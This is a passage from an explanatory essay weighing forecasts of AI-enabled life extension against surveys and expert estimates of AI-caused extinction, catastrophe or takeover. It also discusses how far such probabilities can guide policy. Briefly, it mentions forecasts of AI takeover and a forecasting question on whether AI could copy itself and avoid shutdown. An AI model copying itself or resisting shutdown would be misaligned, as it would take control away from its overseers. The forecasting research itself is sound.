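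His reason was that in 150 years of discovery, no drug has been clinically proven to extend life. Taken literally, this is too strong, since antibiotics and many heart drugs have saved patients who would otherwise have died. The claim is more defensible if it means drugs that extend healthy people's lives by slowing ageing. Zhavoronkov thinks that in the most optimistic case, medicine might reduce a person's biological age within the next decade or so. In the rentosertib study, the largest reduction in estimated biological age on any ageing clock was six years. He expects it would take a decade to prove the drug works against ageing, if regulators approve it at all.

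Zhavoronkov's scepticism is more credible because he has spent years using AI to look for treatments for ageing, and his company would benefit if investors believed that success was near. But he was judging how close medicine is now, while Amodei's compressed century starts only once AI is better than the best scientists at almost everything. The two could therefore disagree mainly about when, or whether, such AI will arrive and how much of the remaining work it could do.

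### Which steps could go faster?

AI has already shortened the search for molecules, and automated laboratories could shorten it further because they can test many more combinations than people can and work at night. Insilico used one to test TNIK inhibition on senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and can release harmful substances. But a treatment that works on cells in a dish may still fail in an animal.

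Better simulations would help most if they predicted which drugs will fail in people. If they doubled the chance of passing phase II from 29% to 58%, the share of drugs that win approval would rise from 8% to 16%, and companies would need half as many candidates for each success. Each successful drug would still take as long to develop as before unless the trials also changed.

For a drug that acts on a known enzyme over a few days, researchers could check a simulation's predictions against thousands of existing results. They have no results from people who have taken a powerful treatment for ageing for 30 years. An AI might infer some long-term effects from animals, genetics and the way damage builds up in the body, but doctors couldn't fully check those inferences until patients had lived through those years.

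It may be possible to shorten trials more than the average times suggest. Patients took rentosertib for 12 weeks in its phase II trial and will take it for 52 weeks in phase III. That is 64 weeks, about 15 months, of a project lasting around nine years. Much of the remaining time goes on raising money, getting permission, recruiting patients, making the drug and analysing results. AI could help with many of these tasks, and governments could speed up others by changing the rules or paying for more hospitals to take part.

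Covid-19 vaccines show how quickly a new vaccine can be tested and authorised. Pfizer and BioNTech began testing theirs in people in spring 2020, and British regulators authorised it that December. Companies overlapped the trial phases and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The main trial had about 43,000 participants, and its final analysis needed only 170 infections, which accumulated in less than four months because the virus was spreading so quickly.

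A treatment for ageing could benefit from the same urgency and money. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that trials of very effective drugs can move much faster. The calculation for rejuvenated 80-year-olds supports this. His argument applies less well to a drug that gradually slows ageing, because the benefit takes years to appear however efficiently researchers run the trial.

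More discoveries could also cause untested drugs to pile up, as untested hypotheses already have for many scientists. The Rundown AI's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients* reports Amodei's June 2026 warning that the systems for evaluating medicines may struggle to keep up with the growing number of candidates.

Detecting rare and delayed side effects would be among the hardest steps to speed up. If a therapy causes a fatal illness in one person in 5,000, a trial of 1,000 people will probably miss it. Recruiting more people would solve that problem, but it wouldn't speed up the detection of harm that takes 15 years to develop. Because the oldest and sickest people have the least to lose from delayed harm, regulators could let them take the treatment first and monitor them closely. Younger people would continue to age while they waited for better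 evidence.

Escape velocity would require medicine to go through this process repeatedly. In de Grey's example, the first therapies give researchers about 30 years to develop better ones. At today's average of ten and a half years from phase I to approval, that is enough for two full rounds of trials and most of a third, if promising candidates are ready each time. Faster trials would allow more rounds, but later therapies might need longer tests because they would have to treat kinds of damage that nobody had lived long enough to experience.

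Patients would also need access to the treatment. At the Macau conference, Kelvin Loh of the insurer AIA said the main question was how to make good care accessible and affordable for millions of people. If a therapy cost $10,000 a year and a billion people took it, the bill would be $10 trillion a year, roughly what the world now spends on all healthcare. Pills like rentosertib usually become much cheaper once their patents expire, but a therapy made from each patient's own cells might stay expensive for far longer.

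## What probabilities have forecasters and researchers given?

Many AI researchers and forecasters have estimated the chance that AI will end humanity. Their answers differ greatly, partly because some estimated the chance of extinction alone, while others included a permanent loss of human control or a catastrophe that most people would survive. The best-known forecasts of much longer lives come from individuals, although one panel has forecast life expectancy under different rates of AI progress.

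### Superforecasters and AI experts in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease.

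Superforecasters and AI experts estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports that the median (middle) estimate for this happening by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For 2030, the superforecasters' median was one in a million and the experts' was one in 5,000.

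The participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by these figures gives roughly the chance it assigned to such a catastrophe killing virtually everyone, about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. These results are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

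The superforecasters' figures imply a less than 2% chance that a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would cause extinction. They thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. That would make sense if they believed an AI might keep looking for survivors, which warheads can't do.

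The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the effective altruism movement has long treated AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

These estimates allow for the possibility that nobody builds AGI this century. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or would transform the economy as much. Under that assumption, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the experts.

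Part of the increase may have come from a change in wording, since the follow-up question was about human extinction and didn't specify AI as the cause. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, so their answer to the follow-up might include the risk from nuclear war and disease.

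In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. The Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports each group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which included an unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. During the project, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The Institute had chosen the participants because they disagreed strongly, so neither median represents the views of a profession.

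### How wording changed AI researchers' answers

AI Impacts' 2023 survey was far larger, covering 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, but its questions grouped extinction with severe disempowerment.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports median answers to three versions of the question. They were 5% when the cause was "future AI advances", both with no deadline and within 100 years, and 10% when the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI.

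The higher figure is odd because losing control of AI is only one way in which advances in AI could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. A war fought with machines under human control, for example, would count only under the broader wording. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The narrower wording may have drawn a higher figure because naming a particular danger made it easier to imagine.

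The mean answers, 14% to 19%, were much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 90%, the median is 5% but the mean is 13.5%.

For another question, researchers assumed that machines would eventually outperform people at every task and divided 100% between possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad was again 5%, but the mean was lower, at 9%. This is surprising, because the assumption should make an AI disaster more likely. Some researchers may have counted disempowerment as bad but not extremely bad. About 68% of researchers considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

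Wording can have far larger effects on people who aren't used to thinking about very small probabilities. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who have more training with numbers.

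Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard University about existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers who had answered the original. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

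Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes people who volunteered forecasts of AI's abilities, most of them junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI better than people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

Opinion polls about policy are harder to turn into probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Someone could favour that because they put the risk of extinction at 50%, or because they put it at 1% and think that is far too high.

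### Newer forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys, which it describes in *Introducing LEAP*. The panel includes superforecasters, members of the public and experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists.

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. This is the catastrophe question from the 2022 tournament, not the extinction question. The panel gave estimates for two scenarios. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

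The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The difference is proportionally larger for 2030, at 0.08% and 1%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would be more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt.

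If these experts also expected about a quarter of such catastrophes to end in extinction, as the 2022 AI experts' medians imply, their 10% estimate for rapid progress would mean a 2.5% chance of extinction by 2100. But the 2026 panel is a different group, and the Institute published no extinction estimate from it alongside these figures.

Combining the two conditional forecasts into one unconditional forecast would require a probability for each scenario. If rapid progress had a 40% chance, for example, and slow progress had the other 60%, the risk by 2100 would be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%. The 23% that the Institute had earlier published for rapid progress was the panel's prediction of what share of its own members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched reality best. That share can't be used as the probability of rapid progress, because someone who is sure that 23% of the panel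 will choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that most members will. The Institute corrected its description of the figure after readers pointed out the difference.

Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters doubted that AI would kill a large part of humanity, which is compatible with accepting that it will cause serious accidents.

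*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 international experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged that 18 of these each had more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 if nothing changed. Examples of such outcomes included more than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) or a loss of over $100 billion, which could happen without anyone dying. The study therefore provides little evidence about extinction.

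### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from huge amounts of data. The Tom's Hardware article *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability in that statement, and "could" is consistent with a very small one.

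Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people at the company believe. He estimated the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one, but his short post didn't explain how he got from those points to his estimate.

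Hubinger's figure is unusually high for literal extinction in such a short period. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 1.1% by 2050. Much of the difference might come from progress in AI since 2022, which has made people expect very capable systems sooner, but Hubinger may also think such systems are more dangerous than those experts did.

In an interview with the television presenter Anderson Cooper, Coxon said the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) responded in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that readers didn't need to worry about extinction by 2030. Marcus thinks Coxon is well placed to report what his former colleagues believe, but doubts that AI experts know much about war or how the world works outside their field. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but says he has never seen a good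 explanation of how it would wipe out all of humanity.

Marcus gave no number, and his position doesn't directly contradict Hubinger's because they were discussing different periods. Someone who expected dangerous AI to arrive in the early 2030s could put the chance of extinction at 0.1% by 2030 and 10% by 2036.

The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, gives two other reasons for doubt. He thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have comparably powerful AI systems on their side. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis challenges the claim about intelligence. Franzen also describes a 9 September poll by Blue Rose Research in which 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. "Threaten" could mean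 almost anything short of extinction, and critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI.

Paul Christiano warned in the same week about loss of control, not extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

### What individuals mean by "doom"

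*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects well-known people's estimates of the probability of doom. They range from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control superintelligence. According to the paper, "doom" may refer to extinction, disempowerment or any existential catastrophe.

Christiano's entry, 46%, is one of several probabilities he published in 2023. It is his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI that made human labour obsolete. He also gave 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most humans dying within those ten years. None of these is a probability of extinction, since even the death of most humans could leave billions alive.

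Two other well-known estimates also concern catastrophe in general, which could include a collapse with many survivors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of something going "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole. Scott Alexander has put the danger at between one in five and one in three.

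Carlsmith gave a 5% probability that humanity would be permanently disempowered by 2070, and later raised it to more than 10%. Hadshar also lists the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120. Fodor gave a 0.0005% chance of extinction by the same year, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's figure.

The table lists different events separately. Where it gives three dates, the results are in the same order. Group results are medians, sometimes with a mean as well.

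| Who and when | Assumption | By | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI causes extinction** | | | |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | None | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.0001%, 0.03%, 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | None | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.02%, 1.1%, 3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | None | About 2036 | More than 10% |
| Turner, 2026 | None | About 2036 | One in three |
| Marcus, 2026 | None | 2030 | Rejects it, without a number |
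| **Extinction, cause not specified** | | | |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AGI by 2070 | 2100, 2200 | 1%, 3% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AGI by 2070 | 2100, 2200 | 6%, 7% |
| **Extinction or severe disempowerment** | | | |
| AI researchers, 2023, on AI advances | None | No deadline | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| AI researchers, 2023, on AI advances | None | Next 100 years | 5% (mean 14.4%) |
| AI researchers, 2023, on loss of control | None | No deadline | 10% (mean 19.4%) |
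| **"Extremely bad" outcome** | | | |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI outperforms people at every task | Long run | 5% (mean 9%) |
| **AI kills over 10% of humanity** | | | |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Slow AI progress | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Rapid AI progress | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 5%, 10% |

### How long do forecasters expect people to live?

In June and July 2026, LEAP's members also forecast US life expectancy, which is now about 79 years. The median expert expected it to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if progress is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

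A gain of 16 years would be impressive, but much less than dramatic life extension. Olshansky and his colleagues calculated in 1990 that ending all circulatory disease, diabetes and cancer, without slowing ageing, would add nearly as much, 15 years. Spread over 2023 to 2100, the 16-year gain is about 0.2 years of life expectancy per calendar year, roughly a fifth of the pace of escape velocity.

The forecast counts against Amodei's prediction that AI could double the human lifespan to 150 within 5 to 10 years. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, which is close to the AI Amodei has in mind. Yet the median expert expected an average American lifespan of only 95 about seventy years later. But a median doesn't show how likely the experts thought much longer lives were. Someone who saw a 30% chance of a life expectancy of 150,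 and otherwise expected about 90, would still give a median of about 90.

Many panel members expected richer people to benefit most. Optimists thought AI would deal with the main causes of death in ways most Americans could use. Some of them pointed out that the United States could add several years to its life expectancy just by catching up with Monaco and San Marino.

The panel had a similar concern about access in its forecasts for infectious disease. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. Many doubted that treatments discovered by AI would be the main way to reduce deaths in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems already prevent people from getting existing treatments.

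Official projections mostly continue past trends and don't assume any breakthrough against ageing. In 2024 the United Nations put global life expectancy at 73.3 years and projected 77.4 by 2054.

Some forecasts estimate the longest lifespan instead of the average. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, holds the record. In 2021 the statisticians Michael Pearce and Adrian Raftery used data on people who had lived past 110 to estimate how high the record might go by 2100. They gave a 68% chance that someone would reach 127 and a 13% chance that someone would reach 130. They too were extrapolating from people who had never taken a treatment that substantially slowed ageing.

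The biologist Steven Austad expects such treatments to make a large difference. In 2000 he bet Olshansky that someone would be alive at 150 in the year 2150. Each put $150 into an investment fund for the winner's descendants, and they later doubled their stakes. Since the stakes are equal, the bet suggests that Austad put the chance above 50% and Olshansky put it below. Austad would win if just one exceptional person reached that age, so his side of the bet is a weaker claim than a doubling of average lifespan.

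### Predicted dates for escape velocity

Gefen reports that Ray Kurzweil now expects escape velocity in perhaps 2032, a little earlier than the mid-2030s date he has given elsewhere. Aubrey de Grey wrote in 2021 that there was a 50% chance of reaching it by 2036. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis advises people not to die "from something stupid" before 2030, after which he expects AI and other technologies to help achieve escape velocity. These are individual predictions by people who have promoted life extension for many years, whereas panels have estimated the risk of extinction.

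If Americans in general reached escape velocity in 2032, their life expectancy would then rise by at least a year every year and pass 140 by 2100. The LEAP experts' median forecast of 95, even with rapid AI progress, is therefore far below the level implied by Kurzweil's prediction. The two forecasts could be easier to reconcile if few people got the treatments.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was less specific at a Wall Street Journal technology conference in November 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) quotes him as expecting "real significant strides" in curing disease over the next 12 to 18 months. He said "death becoming a choice" was also possible, but he gave no date for it, so new cures by 2028 would not confirm that larger claim.

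| Who and when | Prediction | By | Probability or expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | US life expectancy if AI progress is slow | 2100 | 85 years |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | US life expectancy if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | 95 years |
| United Nations, 2024 | World life expectancy | 2054 | 77.4 years |
| Pearce and Raftery, 2021 | Someone reaches 127 | 2100 | 68% |
| Pearce and Raftery, 2021 | Someone reaches 130 | 2100 | 13% |
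| Austad and Olshansky, 2000 | Someone is alive at 150 | 2150 | Bet at equal stakes |
| Amodei, 2024 | Human lifespan doubles to 150 | 5–10 years after very capable AI | No probability |
| De Grey, 2021 | Escape velocity | 2036 | 50% |
| Kurzweil, 2026 | Escape velocity | About 2032 | No probability |
| Diamandis, 2025 | Escape velocity | After 2030 | No probability |
| Brockman, 2026 | Death becomes a choice | No date | "Possible" |

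### Has anyone asked the same people about both?

LEAP comes closest to forecasting both outcomes with the same people. Its standing panel forecast catastrophe in one survey and life expectancy in the next, about a month later, although the Institute doesn't say whether exactly the same people answered both. If AI progress is rapid rather than slow, the median expert forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rises from 2% to 10%, and the forecast for American life expectancy that year rises from 85 to 95 years.

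Both forecasts allow for outcomes less extreme than extinction or dramatic life extension. The catastrophe could leave up to 90% of humanity alive, and life expectancy could reach 95 without anyone aging more slowly. The 10% is a probability, whereas the 95 years is a central estimate, and a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would barely change it. The published medians don't show whether the experts who fear AI most also expect the longest lives.

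The AI Impacts survey shows that many researchers take both very good and very bad outcomes seriously. Nearly two-thirds gave some probability to each extreme. Among those who considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of those who considered bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. But the researchers weren't estimating how long people would live, and an extremely good future might not include a treatment for ageing.

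## How much weight can those probabilities bear?

People can't check forecasts of human extinction the way they check weather forecasts. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament implies a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction by AI this century, and the AI experts' median implies 97%. Because these probabilities are so close, surviving to 2100 would be only slight evidence favoring the superforecasters' forecast over the experts'.

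Forecasts of longer life are easier to check, though some will take a long time to settle. If Kurzweil is right about escape velocity, official statistics should start to show it in the 2030s, but Austad and Olshansky's bet runs until 2150.

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one they want to predict. A car insurer can look at accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. People estimating the risk of extinction from AI have tried the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these involved a machine more intelligent than its makers. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects such a count to suggest a very low chance of extinction, but only from today's technology.

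### Should such probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on these numbers, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, but human extinction from AI has none. A reliable theory can partly make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and from these they can work out how often large ones should happen and how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement.

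They also doubt that a good record on other questions can show whose judgement to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, but the second never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Under one common scoring method, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before their scores reliably showed that the first was better.

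The number is so large partly because the exaggeration affects only one forecast in a hundred. A test using only rare events could be much smaller. Among 1,000 events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about five would happen, but the second forecaster would have predicted ten. Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates small risks in general. It would be harder to show that someone who is good at judging the risk of floods or bankruptcies is also good at judging the risk from AI.

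Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on grounds of legitimacy. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it owes the people this harms an explanation they could reasonably accept, and a probability with no method behind it isn't one. Officials may also misread the number. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

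But a government that ignores the probabilities still has to decide what to do. Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $80 billion and cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, and governments would pay $1 million to prevent one death. Eight billion deaths would then count as an $8,000 trillion loss, and the rule would be worth its cost if the chance of extinction were above one in 10,000. Governments that rejected it would be acting as if the chance were lower or the rule wouldn't work.

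Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. Another pointed out that a forecast may already assume people will take precautions. For example, a low probability of an asteroid disaster might depend on someone deflecting the asteroid, so it would be a poor reason for not deflecting it.

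Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, gives an example of useful probabilities for a one-off event. In December 2021 the site's users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. But these forecasters could draw on earlier invasions and reports of troops at the border, and they found out within months whether they were right.

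A probability also doesn't show how much its author knows. Alexander accepts this in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* but thinks it is harmless. Someone would give heads a 50% chance for a coin they know is fair, and also for one they suspect is biased without knowing which way. People who want to know how much evidence supports a number can ask.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks they should always ask, and proposes adding two numbers to the answer. In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "Belief" that the next roll will be a star is 17%. Up to four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 67%. An estimate based on the three visible sides would be 33%.

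An expert who gives a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe might have plenty of evidence, with Belief and Plausibility both at 25%. Or the expert might have almost none, with Belief at 0.1% and Plausibility at 99.7%. Research would be much more valuable in the second case, but a government that had to act this year would still need a way to turn 0.1% and 99.7% into a decision.

### How well did the forecasters predict AI progress?

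Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can already be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities participants had given to results that AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
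| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts had given the Olympiad result a probability 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters had. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress better should therefore have raised the probability that the experts did from 50% to 79%.

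Over all the questions, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, and human extinction has no such trend to extend.

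Even assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction was only 1%, compared with the experts' 6%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after AGI arrived, which mathematics benchmarks don't test. So although AI has developed faster than the superforecasters expected, that alone is not a reason to raise their estimates a great deal.

Their error could still matter indirectly. If they missed the pace of AI because they generally expect the world to change slowly, the same expectation may have made them too confident that people would have time to deal with a dangerous AI. This possibility is a reason to trust their low estimates less, but it doesn't show how much higher the estimates should be. Accuracy so far doesn't help to choose between the two groups either, because among the tournament's participants it had almost no correlation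 with how likely they thought extinction was.

### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023 with sceptics and people worried about AI risk. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

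The sceptics' median hardly moved, and even the worried group's five-point fall may overstate the effect of the arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the estimates moved so little.

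The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The two sides agreed about much of the longer term. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

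They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

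Many sceptics still thought their own estimates were alarmingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance of it. On that view, what governments should do depends little on which group's estimates they accept.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to analyse what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. The models broke each opinion down into premises and sorted these into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs to find conflicting premises.

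About 40% of the basic conflicts over existential risk were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and 11% about values, although facts made up 39% of the premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems protecting people from bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance after a failure.

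The finding fits the adversarial collaboration and suggests that evidence could in principle narrow the dispute. But podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the analysis can't show which side is right. The models also had to supply many premises that speakers left unstated, including about 43% of the premises about values. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objection to 196.

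### Can multiplying premises mislead?

The sceptics' distrust of long arguments raises a problem for estimates like Carlsmith's, which multiply the probabilities of several premises. People are often reluctant to give a probability close to 100%. If ten steps each have a true probability of 99%, all ten will happen about 90% of the time. Someone who cautiously gives each step 80% will get about 11% for all ten.

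The result also depends on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. If someone lists ten things that must go right for humanity to survive and gives each an 80% chance, survival comes out at 11% and catastrophe at 89%. A forecaster can guard against this by estimating the probability of each outcome separately and checking that the two add up to 100%.

A single chain also understates the total risk if it leaves out other routes to extinction. Five independent routes, each with a 2% chance, would give a total risk of 9.6%.

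A single detailed story can have the opposite effect, because details make it easier to imagine but less probable. In an experiment from the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland that led to a break in relations between Washington and Moscow. Another group estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason, and gave a lower figure. People could make the same mistake about a story in which an AI doubles lifespans with a particular treatment. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises helps to correct it, because each added detail can only lower the product or leave it unchanged.

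In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but argues that averages mislead when people are very unsure about each premise. Suppose an argument has four premises, each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the others. Each premise averages 50%, so the average risk is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. Yet the risk is below 1% in 11 of the 16 combinations and 66% in one.

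Someone in this position should think the risk is probably below 1%. But 6.25% is still the right figure for calculating expected deaths, because it includes the small chance that the danger is very large. The spread also shows how valuable it would be to find out which premises have a 90% probability.

### Do interest rates reveal what investors expect?

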